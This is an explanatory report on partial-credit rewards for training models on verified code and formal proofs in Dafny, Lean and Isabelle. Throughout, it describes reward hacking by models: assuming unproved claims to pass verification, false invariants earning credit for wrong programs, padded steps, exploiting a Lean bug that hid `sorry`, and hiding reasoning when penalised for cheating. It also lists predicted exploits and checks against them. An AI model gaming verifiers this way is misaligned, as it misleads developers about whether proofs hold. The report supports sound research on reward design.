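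The other part looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proving it, such as unchecked assumptions and lemmas without proofs. These constructs differ between verification languages. The audit ignores any that were already in the supplied program and rejects any the model added. In annotation repair, it also rejects changes to the executable code.

Failing either part overrides the verifier's result. In one code generation task, the specification was impossible to satisfy. The model assumed the claim it could not prove, and Dafny reported that every obligation held. The submission was also missing part of the specification, so it scored 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. With a reward based on Dafny alone, the submission would have scored +3.

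Ma and colleagues audit only the submitted program, not the model's reasoning. They cite earlier research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide that reasoning.

On DafnyBench, the audit failure rate started between 10% and 45% and fell in every run, almost to zero for the largest, 35-billion-parameter model. For SWE-Proof code generation, it ended at 0.4%. When the task also included fixing the project, no submission assumed what it was supposed to prove, and the median audit failure rate in training was 0.8% in one run and 0.4% in the other.

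Some of the early failures were editing mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. One model was supposed to add only annotations but rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Another pasted part of its own reasoning into the program. The failure rate therefore fell both because models attempted to cheat less and because they edited more carefully, and the published figures do not separate the two causes.

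The specification comparison gives a strong guarantee because the submission either matches a known original or doesn't, but it can't fix a weak original, like the one for Cowbell Packing. The search for forbidden constructs gives a weaker guarantee because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it is only as good as its list for the language being checked. A failure rate near zero therefore shows that models stopped using the listed constructs, but not whether they use unlisted ones.

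### Silent models, padded episodes and a misled critic

Before Ma and colleagues added the penalty for not submitting, models submitted less and less often over the first 20 training steps. Most early submissions scored close to zero, so submitting nothing was about as good as trying. The penalties for failing the audit may have strengthened the incentive not to submit. For example, if 30% of a model's submissions fail the audit with an average score of −0.5, and the other 70% average 0.1, the overall average is −0.08, which is lower than the 0 it would get by never submitting.

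Scoring episodes with no submission at −1.5 removed this incentive. On three benchmarks that Ma and colleagues kept out of training, the untrained models made no submission in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the benchmark and task, while the trained models submitted something in every episode.

Ma and colleagues give the reward once per episode, not for each turn, to discourage padding. In DafnyBench code generation, the average number of submissions per episode fell from 2.28 early in training to 1.98 late, and responses shrank from about 3,950 tokens to 1,300. In annotation repair, submissions rose from 2.40 to 2.72. The model also recovered more often after a failed first submission (47.2%, compared with 42.9%), so at least some of the extra work was useful, though padding could also have contributed to the rise.

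Ma and colleagues also tried a method with a critic, a second network like the one PPO trains. The training reward rose, but the share of held-out programs that verified fell. They found that the critic learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to recognise from the surface of a program, and largely ignored the obligation ratio. As a result, the model learned to avoid penalties instead of proving more. They therefore used GRPO, which has no critic, for their main runs.

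### Credit for claims that Dafny could not prove

In the exactly-once example, the obligation ratio rose from 0.67 to 1 when the model added two assertions after the loop. One stated that the running count equals the number of times the key occurs in the whole array. Dafny could not prove this assertion, but it assumes an assertion is true when checking the code that follows, so it no longer reported a failed postcondition. The failure was now at the assertion, which was not on the list. Ma and colleagues describe a residual category, weighted the same as safety, for failures that fit none of the five, but here the failed assertion did not lower the ratio.

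In that case the assertion was true and showed exactly where the proof was stuck, so the extra credit was arguably deserved. But a false assertion could move the failure in the same way.

A wrong program earned credit this way in a code generation task about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target. The model's first program moved two pointers towards each other, which works only on sorted arrays, and the task allowed unsorted ones. The model had also copied the postconditions into the loop as invariants. Dafny reported four failures involving these invariants, but it assumed the invariants held when it checked the rest of the method, so it reported no failed postcondition. The list of obligations for code generation comes from the specification, which contains no loop invariants, so the four failures didn't count and the program scored 1.

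The model later wrote a correct search without invariants. It scored only 0.67, so the obligation ratio ranked it below the wrong program. If a group of eight attempts contained one wrong program that scored 1 and seven correct programs that scored 0.67, GRPO would give the wrong program an advantage of +2.65.

This weakness probably did not dominate training. The share of held-out programs that verified rose with the training reward in all the main runs, which would be unlikely if models had mainly collected credit for unproved claims. But the weakness can still leave a model without guidance. In another attempt at the exactly-once task, the model reached a ratio of 1 on its second turn by adding an unproved assertion. It kept varying the assertion until it ran out of turns after 18 submissions, and never completed the proof. It already had the highest score possible for an unfinished proof,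 so it could not learn from the reward whether any later version was closer to a complete one.

One possible remedy is to calculate the ratio only after deleting every annotation that Dafny cannot prove, much as DafnyPro deletes unproved invariants during a search. The two-pointer program would then lose its false invariants, and its postconditions would fail.

### Easy and hard obligations in the same category

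Even without unproved claims, the ratio treats all obligations in a category as equally difficult. For code generation, the list for `Find` consists of its two postconditions, so the reward is the same as the toy reward at the start of this report and can be exploited in the same way. The single line `pos := -1;` and a real search without invariants both score 0.5 and pass the audit.

Developers who reward programs for passing tests have the same problem. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model Qwen3-8B passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems. They called a test easy if more than 80% of the generated programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy before training. Rewarding the share of tests passed left fewer groups without a training signal, but the resulting model could still do worse than one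 trained on a pass-or-fail reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison of each score with the group average. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests, each with a pass rate of 90%, and one hard test with a pass rate of 10%. Programs then pass 82% of the tests on average. A program that passes all nine easy tests but fails the hard one scores 0.9, so GRPO reinforces it. A program that passes the hard test and five easy ones scores 0.6, so GRPO discourages it, even though it passes the test that most programs fail.

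Their remedy gives test *j*, with pass rate $\rho_j$, the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

The numerator makes rarely passed tests count for more, and α controls by how much. In the denominator, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so each test in a large cluster of easy tests counts for less. The small constant δ keeps the calculation stable. With α set to 1 and δ ignored, each easy test in the example has a weight of about 0.045 and the hard test about 0.90. The program that passes only the easy tests now scores 0.41, below the average of 0.46, and the one that passes the hard test scores 1.13.

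A developer could weight proof obligations in the same way, using the share of attempts that prove each one. This would reduce the reward for proving easy postconditions. However, any weights would give the one-line `Find` and the real search equal scores, because both prove the same postcondition and fail the same one.

Ma and colleagues separate them in code generation with a second model, which they first train on annotation repair and then freeze. Whenever the main model submits a program, this proof specialist removes the annotations and writes its own. The system scores both versions, applies the same audit to each and keeps the higher score. The specialist can raise the real search's score from 0.5 to 3 just by supplying the missing invariants. It can't do the same for `pos := -1;`, because no annotation can prove that the target is absent from an array that contains it.

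For the task about two numbers that add up to a target, the specialist supplied the invariants missing from the correct search. This raised the correct search's score from 0.67 to 3, well above the wrong program's 1. In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes on DafnyBench, the main model's program failed and the specialist's version verified. But the specialist has to be good enough at writing proofs. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, training runs with a specialist were indistinguishable from runs without one.

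## Credit for individual proof steps in Lean

The obligation ratio gives each attempt a single score, which GRPO applies to good and bad lines alike. Lean allows finer credit because it checks a proof tactic by tactic and records which tactics raised errors. Kim and Yun used these records to give each tactic its own reward.

### From Lean's error log to a reward for each tactic

Their models write a whole proof in one go, without any reasoning in English. The training software passes the proof to Lean, extracts the tactics from the syntax tree, sorts them by position and finds the first one with an error. If that is tactic *j*, then tactic *k* of proof *Y* gets the reward

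$$\varphi(Y, T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof verifies} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

Every tactic from the first error onward counts as failed, even if Lean accepted it. The model writes from left to right, so Kim and Yun think anything after an error builds on a proof that is already broken.

The software then subtracts a baseline, the share of the group's attempts that verified, which penalizes failures more on easy problems. It adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token normally belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so the model selects the kind of step there.

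Suppose a proof has five tactics and fails at the third. Its tactics receive rewards of −0.05, −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The table shows the total credit at each tactic's first token in groups of four attempts, the group size used in training.

| Attempts that verified | Tactics 1 and 2 | Tactics 3 to 5 | Any tactic in a verified proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | −0.05 | −0.10 | – |
| 1 of 4 | −0.88 | −0.93 | +2.48 |
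| 2 of 4 | −1.55 | −1.60 | +1.50 |

The position of the error matters most when every attempt in the group fails. Failing tactics then get twice the penalty of valid ones, whereas with one success in the group the difference is only about 6%. Tactic credit stays small in groups without a success because the software does not divide it by the group's standard deviation.

All the credit in such a group is negative, but valid tactics can still become more likely. If the model has tried both a valid tactic and a failing one at the same point in a proof, training penalizes both but penalizes the failing one more, and some of the probability the failing tactic loses goes to the valid one.

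Kim and Yun interpret their rewards as a rough form of potential-based shaping, but they do not claim a guarantee that the best policy stays the best. The theorem that provides this guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply, because no fixed score for states could produce their rewards. The same tactic in the same state earns 1 or −0.05 depending on what the model writes later.

### Varying the method

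Kim and Yun tested the parts of the method on STP-Lean, a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on 10,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 32 and 64 attempts on two benchmarks, MiniF2F (mostly competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics).

| Variant | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
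| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| No baseline | 56.7 | 57.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| −0.5 instead of −0.1 from the first error on | 57.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Credit on all of a tactic's tokens | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Credit on the last token | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
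| Credit on the first token and the 10% most uncertain ones | 56.4 | 57.1 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| Credit that includes the rewards of later tactics | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

The full method is best or joint best in three of the four columns, but the margins are small. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems and ProofNet's has 186, so one percentage point is about two problems. The standard deviations are as large as about one point. Dropping the first-error rule lowers the score by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The choice of token makes the clearest difference. With 64 attempts on MiniF2F, placing the credit on the first token alone scores 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than the other placements.

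One variant gives −0.1 to every tactic in a failed proof, so the reward depends only on whether the whole proof verified and ignores where Lean found the error. Compared with the full method, this variant had one slightly better and one slightly worse result on MiniF2F, and it solved about two fewer problems on ProofNet. So there is little evidence that locating the error helps. Some of the method's benefit may come from penalizing failures even when every attempt in a group fails, which is also how Nie and colleagues made small groups more useful. The extra weight on tactic names may account for some of the rest.

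### Padding a failed proof

A model rewarded for every valid step can pad its answer with easy ones. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in informal mathematics in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a reward for correct final answers plus a process reward model's score for each step, and the model learned to write large numbers of very short steps. One answer began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and went on to steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but each still increased the total reward. The total was 146, and no step can score more than 1, so the answer must have had well over a hundred steps.

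The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes the same pattern with two other kinds of process reward. The reward rose while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. Rewarding the proportion of correct steps limits the total reward but does not remove the incentive to add steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which uses such a reward, warns that a model can still learn to produce too many steps. Trivially correct steps raise the proportion, just as trivial claims raise the share of obligations proved when the list of obligations is not fixed.

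Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps above the threshold get zero and steps below it get a negative score. "Delta" subtracts the next step's score from each step's own, so the total for the answer equals the first step's score. Clip gave 30.3%, Delta 30.7% and the two together 31.4%. The remedies therefore prevented the harm, but improved on rewarding correct answers alone by less than a percentage point. A fixed penalty per step did not reliably prevent padding in their tests on artificial answers. For instance, a meaningless step that scores 0.2 still adds 0.1 to the reward after a penalty of 0.1.

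Kim and Yun's rewards resemble Clip because no tactic in a failed proof earns more than −0.05. Even a valid tactic adds a penalty, so the model gains nothing by padding a failed proof.

A model could still reduce its penalties without getting closer to a proof. Lean's `try` command runs a tactic and carries on if the tactic fails. If `nlinarith` would fail, writing `try nlinarith` instead turns the error into a valid step, which halves that step's penalty and can also lower the penalties on later steps. The proof still fails because the goal remains open.

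A model could also exploit the time limit by writing slow proofs. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds and gave every tactic in an unfinished check a reward of 0. In a group where every attempt fails, 0 is the best credit available, so a proof that times out does better than one that fails quickly. Both exploits are predictions, and Kim and Yun report neither.

### Padding a finished proof

In a verified proof, every tactic earns 1, whether or not the proof needs it. When one attempt in a group of four succeeds, the first token of a useless step gets credit of +2.48, compared with +1.73 under GRPO alone.

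Two features of the method limit the effect. When all four attempts at a problem verify, the baseline cancels the tactic credit, so padding gains nothing. The training objective also divides each attempt's update by its length, so each token in a 100-token proof gets half the weight it would get in a 50-token proof. This favours shorter proofs among the successful ones, but in failed proofs padding weakens the penalty on the step that went wrong.

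Kim and Yun report that average proof length stayed stable during training, with or without tactic rewards. This is good evidence against the kind of runaway padding that Gao and colleagues saw, although training lasted only about 22 hours on four graphics cards. Stable length does not show that the steps were useful, because proofs can stay the same length and still contain unnecessary steps.

The printed examples contain some padding. One theorem, from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, assumes that 1 + 2*x* is at least 0. The model trained with tactic rewards starts its proof by deriving this assumption again. The original model's failed attempt has the same redundant step and ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption`. The symbol `<;>` applies a tactic to every goal that the previous step left open. If that step left no goals open, the tactic isn't applied to anything, so this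 kind of padding can't fail.

Pass-or-fail training also doesn't penalize unnecessary steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Leanabell-Prover* that Lean warns about such steps, but they ignored the warnings as long as the proof verified. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProofOptimizer* that provers write needlessly long proofs because they are rewarded only for correctness. One system's proof of an IMO 2025 problem ran to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the informal version.

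Gu and colleagues measured how much of this a program can remove. Lean has a built-in check for tactics that change nothing. Deleting those tactics shortened one prover's MiniF2F proofs from an average of 334 tokens to 302, or about 10%. A model they trained to simplify proofs reduced the average to 75. Most of the excess was therefore in steps that changed something but were avoidable, which Lean's check would miss.

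### Charging for every tactic

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three problems at the 2024 IMO, is penalized for proof steps instead of rewarded for them. According to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, every tactic subtracts 1 point and nothing adds any. The shortest proof therefore gets the highest total.

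On its own, a penalty for each proof step could teach a model to give up, because a two-step failure would be penalised less than a thirty-step proof. AlphaProof avoids this because the model can't choose to end an attempt. A search keeps trying tactics until it finds a proof, finds a disproof or uses up its budget, and the training software discards the failures. The network learns to imitate the tactics in the remaining proofs and to predict how many steps are left from each state. The search then favours states with few predicted steps left. The penalty therefore affects which proofs the search finds, but gives no credit for partial progress.

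When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. If one subgoal takes ten steps and the other takes three, the total is −11 (one for the split and ten for the longer branch), not −14. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into subgoals of similar difficulty. The rule also means that adding seven useless steps to the shorter branch would not change the total.

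*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open system along the same lines, with a reward equal to minus the depth of the proof tree. The system also prunes each proof before training on it, by deleting one tactic at a time and checking whether the rest still works. In a typical run, this simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. The depth penalty therefore still leaves unnecessary tactics in many proofs, and pruning keeps the model from learning to reproduce them.

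The system also rejects any tactic that leads back to an earlier goal. This removed 18% of the otherwise valid tactics in a typical run. Lean raises no error for such a tactic, so it would count as a valid step under Kim and Yun's scheme.

A penalty per step can also lead a model to pack more into each step. *Stop Summation* (2025) found an extreme case in informal mathematics, where a badly chosen baseline penalised answers with more steps and the model ended up writing a single enormous step. Lean's tactics vary widely in power, so a model could similarly replace several simple tactics with one slow, general one. AlphaProof partly guards against this. When several tactics lead to the same state, its search keeps only one, favouring tactics that are short and run quickly.

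### Bonuses for the way a proof is written

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried adding three bonuses to the reward for a successful proof. The first depended on the number of tactics, and the second on their average power, according to a fixed list that scores each tactic by how much it automates. The third rewarded tactics that reduced the number of open goals. They gave these bonuses only to proofs that verified, and their training method leaves out groups in which every attempt fails. The bonuses could therefore rank successful proofs, but they didn't help with problems where every attempt failed, which are the ones partial credit is meant to help with.

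| Reward | MiniF2F problems solved within 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4 |
| With tactic count | 69.2 |
| With automation level | 68.0 |
| With reduction in open goals | 67.2 |

Compared with rewarding only success or failure, adding bonuses for individual proof steps changed the number of solved problems out of 244 by +2, −1 and −3. Ji and colleagues kept the success-or-failure reward for their main runs.

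The bonuses would also have been easy to exploit. Ji and colleagues describe shorter proofs as better, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward. Suppose a group of four attempts has verified proofs of 5 and 25 tactics and two failures that earn 0. With a success reward of 1, the totals are 6, 26, 0 and 0. The 5-tactic proof scores below the mean of 8, so training would discourage it. The training code may differ from the formula.

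The reward for reducing open goals gives 1 to a tactic that closes the only open goal and 0 to one that splits a goal into two. Splitting a goal well is often the most important step in a proof, but a model could earn more by stating trivial claims and closing them. The automation reward would encourage a model to replace a precise step with a powerful general tactic, even when the proof doesn't need one.

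### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun describe a failure of their own method on the first problem of the 2019 IMO. It concerns functions *f* from integers to integers that satisfy

$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

for all integers *a* and *b*. The task is to prove that *f* is either zero everywhere or has the form *f*(*z*) = 2*z* + *c*.

The model split the theorem into its two directions and assumed the equation. It then substituted nine pairs of specific numbers, such as *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and simplified the results. Finally it called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. This raised the first error, because `omega` can't handle the unknown function or the claims about all integers in the goal.

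In the printed proof, 14 valid tactics come before `omega`. Each gets −0.05, and `omega` gets −0.1. The plan had already failed before the `omega` call, though, because no finite list of specific values determines *f* everywhere. The remaining tactics deal with the other direction of the theorem, which is a separate goal. They also get −0.1 each, even if they are correct, because they come after the first error in the text.

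A standard solution also substitutes values into the equation, but keeps one of them general. Setting *a* = 0 and *b* = *n* + 1 gives the same right-hand side as setting *a* = 1 and *b* = *n*. The left-hand sides must therefore be equal, so

$$2\big(f(n+1) - f(n)\big) = f(2) - f(0)$$

for every *n*. The function therefore rises by the same amount at each step, which leaves only a little algebra. In Lean, this substitution and the model's nine are the same kind of tactic and equally valid. In a failed proof they would all get −0.05.

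A valid tactic can also make a proof impossible to finish. When the goal is "P or Q", the tactic `left` commits the proof to P. Lean accepts `left` even if P is false and Q is true, because a proof of P would prove the original claim. The error appears only later, when the model fails to prove P, so the larger penalty falls on that later step even though the mistake was choosing `left`.

Kim and Yun justify their rewards with an idealised model in which a proof succeeds as long as no step raises an error, so every valid step makes success more likely. The nine substitutions are a counterexample. Kim and Yun acknowledge that these valid steps made no meaningful progress.

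Measuring progress requires an estimate of how far a state is from a finished proof. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a model to predict the number of steps remaining, uses the predictions to guide a search, and proposes them as a continuous reward for training. Such a reward could in principle distinguish the useful step from the nine substitutions. But it would bring back a learned score that the model being trained could exploit, for example by producing short, simple-looking goals that are impossible to prove. AlphaProof's estimates of the remaining steps carry less risk, because they only guide the search and the network trains only on finished proofs.

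*IneqAgent* (2026), a system that searches for Lean proofs of inequalities, uses a language model to score each revision's progress from 0 to 1. The model is instructed to check any claimed progress against Lean's output, and not to reward longer text, cosmetic edits or the removal of a `sorry` without a valid proof. A separate test for whether the search has stalled is much less strict, counting any edited draft that compiles as progress even if it proves nothing new.

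## Credit for lemmas, subgoals and loop invariants

A proved lemma is a more solid achievement than a valid tactic, because the verifier has accepted a complete proof of a full statement. The model can also reuse the lemma even if the attempt that produced it fails. Lemmas keep proofs short, since a prover can prove a lemma once and cite it many times. In a chain of ten lemmas that each use the previous one twice, a proof without lemmas would repeat the first argument 512 times. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) bases its case for provers that work through lemmas on this kind of reuse.

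Long proofs therefore often begin as a sketch. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had a general-purpose model write sketches in Lean as a list of `have` statements, which each state a subgoal and end in `sorry`. The following sketch splits the claim that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even into three subgoals:

```lean
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h₁ : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := by sorry
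  have h₂ : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h₃ : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  exact h₁.elim h₂ h₃
```

The last line combines the three subgoals. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning about `sorry`, which confirms that the subgoals together imply the theorem. A natural reward would give the model a third of a point for each `sorry` it replaces with a proof, even though the subgoals differ in difficulty. The `omega` tactic closes the first at once, the other two need some algebra, and in a harder theorem one subgoal can be nearly as hard to prove as the theorem itself.

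### Nine subgoals out of ten

Suppose a sketch splits a theorem into ten subgoals, nine easy and one hard. The table shows how four attempts would score under three rules, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. The average rule gives the share of subgoals closed. The minimum rule gives the score of the worst subgoal, which is 0 if any subgoal is open. The last rule gives credit only for lemmas used in a finished proof.

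| Attempt | Subgoals closed | Average | Minimum | Used in a finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine easy | 0.9 (+1.34) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| B | Seven easy | 0.7 (+0.45) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| C | The hard one and four easy | 0.5 (−0.45) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| D | Three easy | 0.3 (−1.34) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The average provides plenty of signal, but some of it is wrong. Although attempt C closed the one subgoal that the other attempts couldn't, GRPO discourages it. The other two rules provide no signal, like a pass-or-fail reward.

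If attempt D had closed all ten subgoals, it would get an advantage of +1.17 under the average, but attempt A would still get +0.65 for leaving out the hard part. Under either of the other rules, D would get +1.73 and each of the rest would get −0.58.

Those two rules differ when an attempt states more lemmas than it needs. If a finished proof uses ten lemmas and the attempt also states an eleventh that the model neither proved nor used, the minimum is 0 even though the theorem is proved. The last rule ignores the eleventh lemma and gives credit for the ten the proof uses.

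Attempts A and C together contain a complete proof, since Lean checks each subgoal separately, whichever attempt its proof came from. A developer who pools the proved subgoals can therefore give credit for all ten under the last rule, even though no single attempt in the group succeeded. Pooling only works if the attempts use the same list of subgoals.

When the model writes the list of lemmas itself, the reward also has to depend on how good that plan is. The next table compares three plans by the model's chance of proving each lemma. If the lemmas succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing the whole proof is the product of these chances.

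| Plan | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine lemmas at 95%, one at 1% | 0.856 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Nine lemmas at 95%, one false | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| Two lemmas at 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The average barely distinguishes a plan that works once in about 160 tries from one that can never work, and it ranks both far above a plan that works once in six. The minimum and the product rank the plans correctly, but they need success rates, and one attempt per lemma only gives a yes or no. Even with eight attempts, the 1% lemma would usually fail every time, just like the false one.

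### Keeping the planned lemmas

Ren and colleagues used subgoals mainly to prepare training data. Their general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the sketches, and a smaller model with 7 billion parameters tried to prove the subgoals one at a time. When the smaller model could prove every subgoal of a theorem but not the whole theorem directly, Ren and colleagues combined the subgoal proofs into a full proof. They then fine-tuned the new prover on these full proofs and DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

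Ren and colleagues then trained the prover with GRPO, mostly on a pass-or-fail reward. The model listed lemmas in its reasoning before writing the proof, but the proof often departed from the list. So early in training, they added a consistency reward, which penalised a proof for leaving out any of the planned `have` lemmas. They report that this made proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps, but they give no results from a run without it.

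This reward depends on whether the planned lemmas appear in the proof, so it is a weak measure of whether they were worth planning. Two predicted exploits are planning one trivial lemma and keeping it, and keeping lemmas that the final argument never uses. The reward also penalises a correct proof that takes a shorter route than the plan. Using it only early in training limits the harm, because the model is later rewarded only on the verifier's verdict.

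*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, also adds only a small incentive to the reward. The reward is 1 for a proved theorem and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas before it attempts the main theorem.

Ren and colleagues also turned the subgoals into separate training problems, some with the earlier subgoals as assumptions and some without. Each problem is marked pass or fail, so the results don't have to be added up. They used these problems in a stage that fine-tunes on successful proofs, but the approach would also suit GRPO. If the model solved a subgoal 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain only successes and have no effect on training. Easy subgoals would therefore contribute less and less as the model improved, and would no longer compete with the hard one.

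Ji and colleagues prompted a model to produce subgoals, but success rates were consistently low, and they called using reinforcement learning for this an open question. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports that reinforcement learning can train a model to decompose proofs, and that working through lemmas helped training get past plateaus.

### Paying for lemmas when the theorem fails

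An earlier system rewarded lemmas much more directly. In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The model could propose lemmas in the middle of a proof and prove them separately, using further lemmas if necessary. Any lemma it proved earned the full reward, even if the proof of the theorem failed.

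Dong and colleagues call a proof locally correct if Isabelle accepts it when every proposed lemma counts as true. The proof is globally correct if the lemmas have correct proofs too, and they allow these proofs to come from different attempts. A locally correct proof with length *h* and lemmas $l_1, \dots, l_k$ gets the training weight

$$w = \gamma^h \prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

where *V* is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove a lemma, and γ is slightly below 1, to favour shorter proofs. A proof that is not locally correct gets 0. This is the product rule from the table above, and it leaves some signal when no proof is complete. Nine lemmas rated at 0.95 and one at 0.01 would give a weight of only 0.006 before the length penalty. The rule is only as good as the estimates, though, and a false lemma that looks provable would receive a high one.

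On held-out theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large Isabelle library, training with lemma credit raised the share solved within 16 attempts from 40.8% to 45.5%. Dong and colleagues had also fine-tuned a model to write proofs directly, without proposing lemmas. It solved 43.4%, so much of the gain only closed the gap with that model. On theorems added to the library more recently, the two models performed about equally, at 39.5% and 39.4%. On MiniF2F's test problems, the model trained with lemma credit did slightly worse, solving 39.3% against 40.6%, and did not propose meaningful lemmas.

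The improvement came mostly from theorems whose original proofs had at most two levels of lemmas. Both models did poorly on theorems with deeper proofs, where decomposition should help most.

### Raising a lemma count cheaply

If every proved lemma earns credit, a model can collect it in many ways without getting closer to proving the theorem. The table separates the ways researchers have seen in training from those that are still predictions.

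| Exploit | Status | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Trivially true lemma, such as 1 = 1 | Predicted | Remove the lemma and see if the proof still works |
| True lemma that does not help the theorem | Observed by Dong and colleagues | The same, but only if the theorem's proof works |
| Rephrased copy of a known lemma | Observed by Dong and colleagues | Test whether either version implies the other |
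| Same lemma several times in one attempt | Predicted | Count each statement once |
| Theorem restated as a lemma | Predicted | Reject lemmas that directly imply the theorem |
| Lemma that rests on another left as `sorry` | Predicted | List the axioms behind each lemma |
| Plan chosen because its parts are easy | Predicted | Score the hardest part |

Dong and colleagues anticipated some of these. They discarded any proof with a lemma that directly implies the theorem, and deleted lemmas that a proof did not need. But the second filter requires a working proof of the theorem, so it can't be used when that proof fails, which is when credit for lemmas matters most. For example, when the model tried to prove that the shortest path from a point in a graph to itself has length 0, it proposed the lemma that the shortest path between two points is no longer than any other path between them. The proof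 of the theorem contained several mistakes, but the lemma was true and the model proved it, so they trained on it.

Dong and colleagues also found lemmas that merely rephrased ones in the training data. In one, "if *A* is a subset of *B*" was a separate assumption instead of part of the statement. They regard such copies as harmless extra practice. That may be true for a model that trains on each lemma separately, but if the reward were the number of lemmas per attempt, each copy would increase the reward.

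A lemma that depends on `sorry` only through another lemma is harder to notice. Suppose a model states the theorem itself as a lemma, leaves its proof as `sorry`, and uses it to derive the cases *n* = 1 to *n* = 9. Lean warns about `sorry` only in the lemma that contains it, so the other nine lemmas compile without a warning. A reward equal to the share of lemmas without warnings would be 0.9, although none of the ten has been proved. Listing the axioms each lemma depends on reveals the problem, because `sorryAx` appears for all ten.

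*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. The tactic `apply?` searches for a library result that fits the goal, and under some conditions Lean failed to report that the tactic had left a `sorry` behind, so unfinished proofs passed. The bug may explain why the small model solved 13 university competition problems that the 671-billion-parameter version could not, often using the same unusual facts about the sizes of sets. This result had puzzled Ren and colleagues, who described it as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail reward would also reward such proofs, but credit for individual subgoals would reward them even when the rest of the proof failed.

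### Scoring a plan by its hardest lemma

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prove in Lean that programs meet their specifications. The model splits the theorem into lemmas before it tries to prove them. The reward for a split is therefore an estimate of how much easier the lemmas are than the theorem, since the number of lemmas the model will prove isn't yet known.

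The estimate counts operators, such as "and", "for all", addition and the program's own functions. If the theorem *G* contains *d*(*G*) operators, the score for lemmas $L_1, \dots, L_k$ is

$$S = v \times \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar d}{d(G)}\right), \qquad \bar d = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

The quantity $\bar d$ is a smooth maximum, so the largest lemma counts most, and *T* controls how much the others count. The factor *v* is 1 if the plan passes two checks and 0 otherwise. Lean must accept a proof of the theorem from the lemmas that uses all of them, and a test on random inputs must find no counterexample to any lemma.

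In one of their examples, the theorem has 18 operators and the model splits it into two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators. The table compares this split with three invented plans, with *T* set to 1 and all of them assumed to pass both checks.

| Operators in each lemma | Average | Smooth maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.54 |
| 7, 8 and a copy of the 8 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 0.51 |
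| Nine with 3, one with 17 | 4.4 | 17.0 | 0.06 |
| 18 (the theorem restated) | 18 | 18 | 0 |

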